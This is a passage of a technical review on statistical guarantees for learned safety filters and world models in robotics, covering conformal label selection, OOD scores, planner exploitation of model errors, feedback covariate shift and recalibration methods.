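The left side is a cautious estimate of how many unsafe states are among the R. For example, with 199 labelled states, 1,000 unlabelled ones and a 10% target, a cutoff that accepts 400 is allowed if at most seven unsafe labelled states pass. With seven, the estimate is 40, exactly 10% of 400. An eighth would raise it to 45, so the cutoff would have to be stricter.

A 10% false discovery rate is an average over repeated draws, so a procedure could meet it by selecting only safe states nine times out of ten and only unsafe ones the tenth time. Haroon and Fleming's guarantee instead limits how often more than 25% of the selected states are unsafe, but it doesn't limit how large the unsafe share can be when it exceeds 25%.

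Labelling a random sample of the pool also helps when a model generates the data. A policy's rollouts are not exchangeable with recorded drives, but a random sample of them is exchangeable with the remaining rollouts. Jin and Candès extend their guarantee to random sampling without replacement from a fixed pool. Engineers would still need a simulator or a real trial to label the sample, and they would need a new sample each time the policy changed.

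*ConfHit* (2026) notes that researchers have extended both single and multiple conformal tests to covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. These extensions could let engineers reuse some old labels, but not for kinds of state that the old sample lacks.

### Limiting errors in model-assigned labels

The same approach applies when a model assigns the labels. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) assume that each label is wrong unless the model's uncertainty is unusually low compared with its uncertainty on examples it is known to have mislabelled. After they correct for how often the model is wrong, the cutoff matches the one in the 400-state example, with wrong labels in place of unsafe states. On a set of hard mathematics problems with a 5% error target, 4.7% of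 the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 11.3% for another method.

Huang and colleagues leave the rejected samples for people, stronger models or no label at all. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, have experts label them, and they limit the error over the complete dataset. The model labels every sample whose uncertainty is below a threshold u, and experts label the rest. If the experts are always right, the overall error is

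L(u) = (number of wrong model labels with uncertainty below u) / (number of samples).

Experts first label a random sample, which gives an upper confidence bound on L(u) for each possible threshold u. The method then raises the threshold until the bound exceeds the error limit. L(u) can only grow as u rises, so the final threshold is too high only if the bound is wrong where L(u) first crosses the limit. Because only that bound has to hold, the bounds need no correction for the number of thresholds, as with the fixed order of tests.

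Candès and colleagues tested the method with an error limit of 5% and a 95% chance of meeting it. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, labelled the texts, and an image classifier labelled the ImageNet photographs. The table compares the method with using only the model's labels and with a fixed rule that sends samples to experts when the model's uncertainty is at least 10%.

| Data | Error, model alone | Error, fixed rule | Error, calibrated threshold | Expert labels saved by calibrated threshold |
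|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Headlines on global warming | 24.8% | 10.1% | 4.6% | 28% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 18% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 3.2% | 4.7% | 60% |

The fixed rule broke the 5% limit on two of the four datasets, while the calibrated threshold met it on all of them.

The error limit applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels. If a model labels 60% of the samples and experts label the rest correctly, a 5% limit allows up to 8.3% of the model's labels to be wrong. In a safety filter, those errors could cluster in one dangerous region, such as high speeds. The loss could count only wrong "safe" labels, but limiting their total number would not prevent clustering.

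### Using an OOD score as the ranking

All of these procedures accept any score that engineers fix before drawing the labels, so an OOD score could replace the safety or uncertainty score:

- In Haroon and Fleming's method, engineers could rank each trajectory by its largest OOD score and test the most familiar 15% first.
- In Jin and Candès's method, they could sort states by OOD score and use the labelled states to find the loosest cutoff.
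- In the method of Candès and colleagues, the model would label familiar states and experts would label unfamiliar ones.
- Bates and colleagues already use scores that measure unfamiliarity, but their guarantee covers the samples they flag.

If the score were unrelated to the errors, the guarantees would still hold, but the procedures would be much less useful. Suppose 40% of a pool's trajectories are unsafe, and familiar ones are as likely to be unsafe as unfamiliar ones. The most familiar 15% would also be about 40% unsafe. With 30 labels, such a selection would have only about a 0.15% chance of passing the test and being certified.

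An OOD score is more useful when unfamiliarity is the main cause of the errors. Suppose a network trained on slow driving assigns labels to 10,000 states, of which 8,000 are slow and 2,000 are fast. It mislabels 1% of the slow states and half of the fast ones, but it is most confident about the fast ones. An overall error limit of 2% allows 200 wrong labels in the dataset.

If engineers rank the states by the network's confidence, its labels for the first 400 fast states use up the whole allowance, and experts must label the other 9,600. If engineers rank them by a score based on speed, the network can label all 8,000 slow states, with 80 errors, and about 240 fast ones. Experts then label only 1,760. (These figures leave out the margin for sampling error.)

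Huang and colleagues showed the opposite risk when they compared three scores on ImageNet. The energy score, which researchers often use to detect unfamiliar inputs, separated correct labels from wrong ones poorly, so their procedure accepted few of the correct labels. The classifier's own confidence worked much better. Huang and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, the best score is the probability that the label is wrong. An OOD score can rank samples the same way only if labels become less reliable as states become less familiar.

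## Whether refusing unfamiliar samples makes the controller safer

Engineers refuse unfamiliar samples in the hope of building a safer controller. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The OOD score rises where training data are sparse.
2. Labels are more accurate where training data are plentiful.
3. The error rate from calibration still holds for the samples that the rule meets in use.
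4. Removing bad labels helps the controller more than losing the other refused samples hurts it.

Out-of-distribution scores often rise where data are sparse, but the networks in an ensemble can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Labels are usually better where data are plentiful, but Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses a network's mistakes on familiar ones. Engineers can test both relationships on held-out data. Calibration and lost data are harder to assess in advance because they depend on what the controller does later.

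### Searching among accepted plans

A calibrated error rate applies to samples drawn the same way as the calibration samples. A planner instead picks the candidate plan with the best predicted outcome. Suppose 1,000 candidates pass the acceptance rule and the world model is wrong about 20 of them. A plan picked at random would be one of those 20 only 2% of the time. But if the model's error makes one of those 20 look better than every other candidate, the planner will pick it.

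*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured this effect with published world models. In the main tests, the planner sampled 300 action sequences, kept the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and sampled the next 300 around those. It repeated this 30 times, and the researchers executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms, and in Cube a robot arm moves a cube.

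| Measure | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best success rate after any round | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Success rate after 30 rounds | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Solved problems that the final plan fails | 52% | 16% | 7% |
| Success rate with actions kept in the training range | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

On Wall, success peaked after 11 rounds and fell to 0.28 after 60. Over the 30 rounds, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on the three tasks. Keeping every action within its training range helped on Wall but lowered success on the other two tasks. The failed plans on Cube mostly combined ordinary actions in ways that the model mispredicted.

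OOD scores did not reliably separate failed plans from successful ones. The distance from the predicted final state to its nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, no better than guessing. The best of the other scores computed from predictions reached 0.56 and 0.63. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted outcomes looked like the goal, so the model predicted that almost all the failed plans would end in states as close to the training data as real images are.

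On Wall, the planner was exploiting wrong labels in the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the camera images. A model fine-tuned on corrected positions reached a success rate of 0.82. A test for unfamiliarity gives no reason to reject the mislabeled samples, because they come from the training set.

Checking each plan's actions against its predicted states worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer, from two consecutive states, the sum of the actions between them. They then penalised plans whose actions did not match the sums inferred from the predicted states. This raised the success rate on Wall from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining the world model.

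Longer searches do not always do this much damage. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and in six of them the final plan failed on at most 8% of the problems the search had already solved. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about 2 units, but a gradient-based planner overestimated it barely more than a sampling-based one did. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) reports that penalising novel states helped planners in simulated manipulation tasks.

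Theory suggests that no learned model is completely immune to exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that if policies may vary freely over time, any learned model that ranks them differently from their true order must reverse at least one pair. The proof excludes cases where every policy has the same value. A search could prefer the worse policy in such a pair, though the theorem does not establish how likely the search is to find one. Adding networks to an ensemble may not help. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which concerns networks that score text, notes that members with different starting weights may still make the same errors where the search ends up.

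### How one wrong label widens the accepted region

Adding accepted samples to the training set can also widen the range of states the rule accepts. Suppose the recordings cover speeds up to 5 m/s, and the rule accepts a state if its speed is within 1 m/s of a speed in the training set. The rule accepts a state at 6 m/s, and once that state is in the training set, it also accepts one at 7 m/s. The labelling network extends its boundary in a straight line, so it predicts stopping distances of 3.5 metres at 6 m/s and 4.5 metres at 7 m/s. The true distances are 3.6 and 4.9 metres.

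In the first round, the pool contains a state in which the car is moving at 6 m/s, 3.55 metres from the wall. The rule accepts this state and the network labels it safe, although the car needs another 5 centimetres to stop. Engineers add the state to the training set and retrain both the network and the detector.

In the second round, the pool contains a car at 7 m/s and 4.6 metres from the wall. The first detector would have refused it because it is 2 m/s faster than any car in the original recordings. The retrained detector accepts it because the training set now includes 6 m/s. The network again labels the car safe, but this time the car is 30 centimetres too close to stop before the wall. If the process continues at 1 m/s per round, the accepted region reaches 15 m/s in the tenth round, where the learned boundary is 10 metres too close to the wall.

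A simulated stop from 6 m/s would reveal the problem, which checking the network against its own labels would miss because the two agree. The simulated stop would also start to move the boundary towards the true curve.

A frozen detector prevents the spread, because 7 m/s stays 2 m/s away from the original recordings no matter how many labels the network adds. In *Beyond Penalization*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fix their detectors and thresholds before training a policy. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, keep updating their rejection test on labels that the test helped to assign. Even with a frozen detector, a planner can still search for unfamiliar samples that the detector fails to flag, and engineers still need to update the detector when they collect real data at higher speeds.

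### Feedback covariate shift

Retraining a policy also changes which states it meets. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. It has three steps:

1. Labelled training samples come from a fixed distribution.
2. Those samples determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance because a policy trained on them chooses where to drive.
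3. New inputs come from the new distribution, while the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same.

The car's brakes still slow it at 5 m/s², but a policy that has learned to drive faster reaches high speeds more often. The rank argument behind conformal prediction then fails because the new drive and the recorded ones are not exchangeable. If the new drive had been one of the recordings, the policy would have been different, and so would the drives it produced.

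*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers robots operating among agents that react to them. When engineers use calibration data to make a robot more cautious, the other agents start to behave differently too, so the calibration data no longer describe their behaviour.

Safe calibration runs can still produce an unsafe filter. In *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025) calibrate a safety margin from the model's errors and assume that new errors are exchangeable with the old ones, even if the controls differ. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample.

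The filter must keep a quantity x at or above zero. The model predicts that x changes at rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, which has the opposite sign. Each run lasts 2 seconds and starts with x between 0 and 1. The calibration runs use u = −0.3, which raises x, so every run is safe. The model's error stays below 1.34 in 90% of these runs, and the filter uses 1.34 as its margin.

Near x = 0, the filter applies a u of about 1.34 because the model predicts that this will raise x. The input lowers x instead, and every run leaves the safe set. A larger margin would make the filter push harder in the wrong direction.

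### What recalibration restores

The main remedies need different information and restore different guarantees.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | The ratio of new to old input densities | The error rate, averaged over calibration sets |
| Fresh calibration data | New runs with true outcomes | The error rate for the policy that made those runs |
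| Allowance for policy change | A limit on how fast errors grow as the policy changes | The error rate for the next policy |
| Limit on policy change | A safe starting policy and known action probabilities | An average loss close to the target |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The true outcome after each step | The error rate, averaged over a long run |
| Frozen detector | No retraining on model-assigned labels | No error rate, but the accepted region cannot spread |

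*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration sample by its probability density under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. For example, if 10% of recorded drives are fast but 50% of the new policy's drives will be, each fast calibration drive gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each slow one gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

If 90 of 99 calibration drives are slow and the nine fast ones all score higher, the ordinary 5% threshold is the fifth-smallest fast score. For a new fast drive, the weighted threshold is the largest of the nine. The weighted rule accounts for the extra fast drives, but its threshold depends heavily on nine recordings.

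If there are no fast recordings, computing the weight would require dividing by zero. *KMM-CP* (2026) formally states that the calibration distribution must cover every region the new distribution can reach. Weighting therefore cannot calibrate the rule for states wholly outside the recordings, which are the states that most need an OOD score.

Feedback makes the weights even harder to calculate. For each sample, Fannjiang and colleagues calculate the probability that it would have been the new input if the model had been trained on the remaining samples. This restores the guarantee but requires knowing how the whole design process would have responded to different data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) notes that when a policy learns over several rounds, ordinary density ratios for single samples do not account for this dependence on earlier data.

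Weights can also be approximate. Hsu and Tsukamoto describe a version whose guarantee falls from 1 − δ to

1 − δ − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the share of the total weight given to calibration sample i, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of all the scores and their distribution after swapping sample i with the new one. With δ = 0.05 and a weighted average distance of 0.2, for example, the guarantee falls from 95% to 75%. Engineers usually cannot measure those distances without data from the new policy.

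New calibration runs restore the guarantee for the policy that produced them, but the guarantee does not carry over if engineers then use the results to change the policy. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that recalibrates repeatedly until the distribution settles but does not guarantee the error rate after each update.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues add an allowance for the next policy change. If q is the newly calibrated error and r is the current margin, the next margin r′ must satisfy

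r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how much the error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With r = 2.75, q = 2.3 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid margin is 2.40 instead of 2.3. The drawback is that a worst-case value of κ can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

The test used a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and aimed to keep the model's error within the margin in 90% of runs. The error stayed within the margin in 66.8% of runs with a single calibration, 87.2% with recalibration every round, and 99.8% with the allowance added. None of the three methods led to a collision in this test, even though the first two missed the 90% target.

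Choosing a policy because its calibrated risk looks low introduces another bias. Suppose each of 20 policies would cause a violation in 25% of runs, and engineers test each policy with 50 separate runs. There is about a 60% chance that at least one policy shows seven or fewer violations, an apparent rate of at most 14%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build the choice into the calibration. They start from a safe policy π₀ and limit how far an optimised policy π can depart from it:

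π_β(u | x) ∝ min{π(u | x), β·π₀(u | x)}.

If π₀ takes an action 1% of the time and β is 5, the method caps that action's probability at 5% before rescaling. It raises β from a low value until the estimated risk, weighted for the change in policy, would exceed the target. The final guarantee also includes a term for how much β depends on any single calibration sample.

Prinster and colleagues used the method to select training samples from three datasets, including one on robot-arm movement. The method kept the rate of constraint violations at the 20% target while the model's test error fell. The error sometimes ended lower than it did with no limit on selection. They invented the constraint for these tests, so the 20% is not a rate of physical accidents.

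**Adapting during use.** Adaptive conformal inference adjusts an error margin as outcomes arrive. If δ is the target error rate and δₖ is the rate that the margin currently aims for, the update is

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + η(δ − eₖ),

where η is the step size and eₖ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the margin and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, an error lowers δₖ by 0.0095, which widens the margin. Each correct prediction raises δₖ by 0.0005, so it takes 19 of them to cancel one error.

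This controls the long-run average without assuming exchangeability, but the errors can still cluster. A car could meet a 5% target with 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, all of them at high speed. The rule also treats a near miss and a serious crash alike. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces eₖ with eₖ(1 + βc), where c is the cost of a safety violation and β here sets its weight. With c = 0.5 and β = 4, one error lowers δₖ by 0.0295, about three times as much as under the original rule.

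These updates require observing the state that follows an action. A running robot can do this, but a learner labelling old recordings cannot observe the outcome of an action that nobody took.

### What refused samples could teach

A refused sample may provide more information than many accepted samples combined. Suppose engineers know that stopping distance is cv² and estimate c from 100 stops spread evenly between 0 and 5 m/s, each with measurement noise of 0.5 metres. The standard error at 15 m/s is then about 1 metre. Adding one accurate stop from 15 m/s would reduce it to about 0.45 metres, because under this formula that stop provides about four times as much information as the other 100 combined.

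A wrong label can do even more harm. If the labelling network assigns that stop its extrapolated distance of 12.5 metres instead of 22.5, the fitted distance drops to about 14.5 metres at 15 m/s, and from 10 metres to 6.4 at 10 m/s. Refusing the sample gives a lower expected squared error at 15 m/s if the chance of a mistake this large exceeds about 1.3%.

Refusing the label helps less if the filter does not use the formula, because the filter could extrapolate to the same 12.5 metres anyway. In that case, refusing helps only if the filter extrapolates better than the labelling network or the car has another safeguard at high speed.

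### Seeking out uncertain states

Robots can collect the missing data where a simulator is available. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, train a monitor to predict whether a balancing controller can save a humanoid robot from falling. Recordings that start from a narrow range of positions cover few of the states near the limit of recovery. The method adds more in rounds:

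1. Train the monitor and an uncertainty score on the current data.
2. Train an explorer to push the simulated robot towards uncertain states while avoiding those that the monitor confidently classifies as unrecoverable.
3. Take up to five uncertain states from each exploratory run.
4. Start the balancing controller from those states, use the outcomes as labels, and repeat.

The explorer has to reach each state by moving the robot, because placing it directly in arbitrary positions can make solid bodies overlap, which produces false simulation results.

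Feng and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car with a fixed speed and limited steering. With random exploration, the monitor recognised 27% of recoverable states with low uncertainty. This rose to 41% when the random exploration kept a steady bias during each run, and to 66% with the trained explorer. Letting the explorer also move the car sideways raised it to 92%, so most of the remaining gap came from states the car could not otherwise reach.

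On a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, 30 rounds took about six hours. In tests on unfamiliar states produced by strong pushes, the share of recoverable states that the monitor classified correctly rose from 67% to 89% overall, and from 43% to 87% among the most difficult states. At the end, about 94% of the states it classified as recoverable really were.

These results support collecting labels where the monitor is uncertain, at least when the simulator is accurate. With a normal walking controller and pushes of up to 0.3 seconds, falls dropped from 12.2% without the monitor to 8.9% with it. Because this compares the monitor with no monitor, it does not show how much the extra labels reduced falls. The finished system still treats uncertain states as unrecoverable, and Feng and colleagues note that its outputs remain uncalibrated.

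High uncertainty alone may be a poor guide to which states to collect. In *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), an explorer that sought only uncertainty improved the model around the main policy less efficiently than one that sought only reward. Seeking uncertain states from which the system could recover gave the best results.

### Unfamiliar actions with familiar results

Even without a simulator, a learner can treat some unfamiliar actions differently from others. DOSER, a method by Wang and colleagues, trains one network to restore recorded actions from noisy copies and another to do the same for recorded states. It marks an action or state as unfamiliar when the restoration error exceeds a threshold. The thresholds are percentiles of the errors on the training data, so they have no conformal guarantee.

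When the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, DOSER uses a learned dynamics model to predict the next state. It classes the action as beneficial if that state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state predicted after the best familiar action. Beneficial actions receive a bonus based on the difference in value between the two predicted states. DOSER classes all other unfamiliar actions as detrimental and lowers their values.

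For example, full braking may be unfamiliar in a situation where the recorded driver always held a steady speed, but it may still lead to a state that another drive covered. A uniform penalty on unfamiliar actions would discourage braking in that situation, whereas DOSER could encourage it.

Wang and colleagues compared three treatments on nine sets of recordings from simulated robots. The table gives average scores on a scale where 100 matches an expert policy.

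| Robot | Penalise all unfamiliar actions | Penalise only detrimental ones | Also reward beneficial ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.6 |
| One-legged hopper | 104.9 | 104.6 | 106.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 96.8 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| All nine datasets | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.2 |

The full method scored higher than the uniform penalty on every dataset, though often by less than the variation between training runs. Its largest gain was 4.2 points, on mixed-quality recordings of the runner. Most of the average gain came from the bonus rather than from not penalizing beneficial actions. The tests measured reward, so they do not show whether fewer penalties would make a safety filter more dangerous.

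DOSER also depends on the dynamics model correctly predicting the results of untried actions. If the model predicts a false escape like the one in UNISafe's example, DOSER could classify the action as beneficial because the predicted state looks familiar.

### Labelling refused samples

Engineers can instead send refused samples to a simulator or a person. Each label can take a lot of work when outcomes vary. Feng and colleagues varied the number of simulated runs used for each directly measured label on a simple system, a point mass with noisy motion. Coverage is the share of recoverable states recognised with low uncertainty.

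| Runs per label | Coverage | Starting states collected | Total time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 486,626 | 80 |
| 10 | 83% | 405,432 | 80 |
| 100 | 94% | 60,884 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 53,524 | 71 |

Using more runs per label did not lengthen the whole process, because accurate labels reduced the need for further exploration. The trade-off would be different on a physical robot. Each such label for the humanoid took 32 runs of 3 seconds, so 1,000 labels would take about 27 hours, not counting resets and repairs after falls.

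People can label some failures without a simulator. In *SAFER* (2026), researchers stage driving failures offline and an expert annotates them. The system then updates its world model on states the planner reaches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) similarly corrects the trajectories a planner produces and retrains the model on them. This adds training data where the planner has been exploiting the model's errors.

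For states near the safety boundary, a simulated or physical braking test is more reliable than a person's judgement.

Engineers can't tell from the labels for refused samples how many accepted labels are wrong, so they should reserve part of the budget for checking accepted labels at random. If they checked 200 and found no errors, they could say with 95% confidence that at most 1.5% of the accepted labels are wrong.

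### When the argument holds

The case for refusing unfamiliar samples is strongest when a system meets these conditions:

- Wrong labels are concentrated among high scores in a checked sample of states that the current policy reaches. A sample of old recordings cannot establish this.
- The detector learns only from true labels, and engineers recalibrate it or limit the change whenever they update the policy.
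- The planner does not rely on predicted value and familiarity alone. It also needs a check, such as comparing a plan's actions with its predicted states, that still works after a search.
- Refusing by score produces a safer controller than refusing the same number of samples at random, without leaving the robot unable to do its job.
- The controller has a safe response wherever engineers refused the data, or they obtain true labels there.

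If a car has been recorded only at speeds up to 5 m/s, a speed limiter could meet the last condition, because the filter would never have to evaluate a state at 15 m/s.
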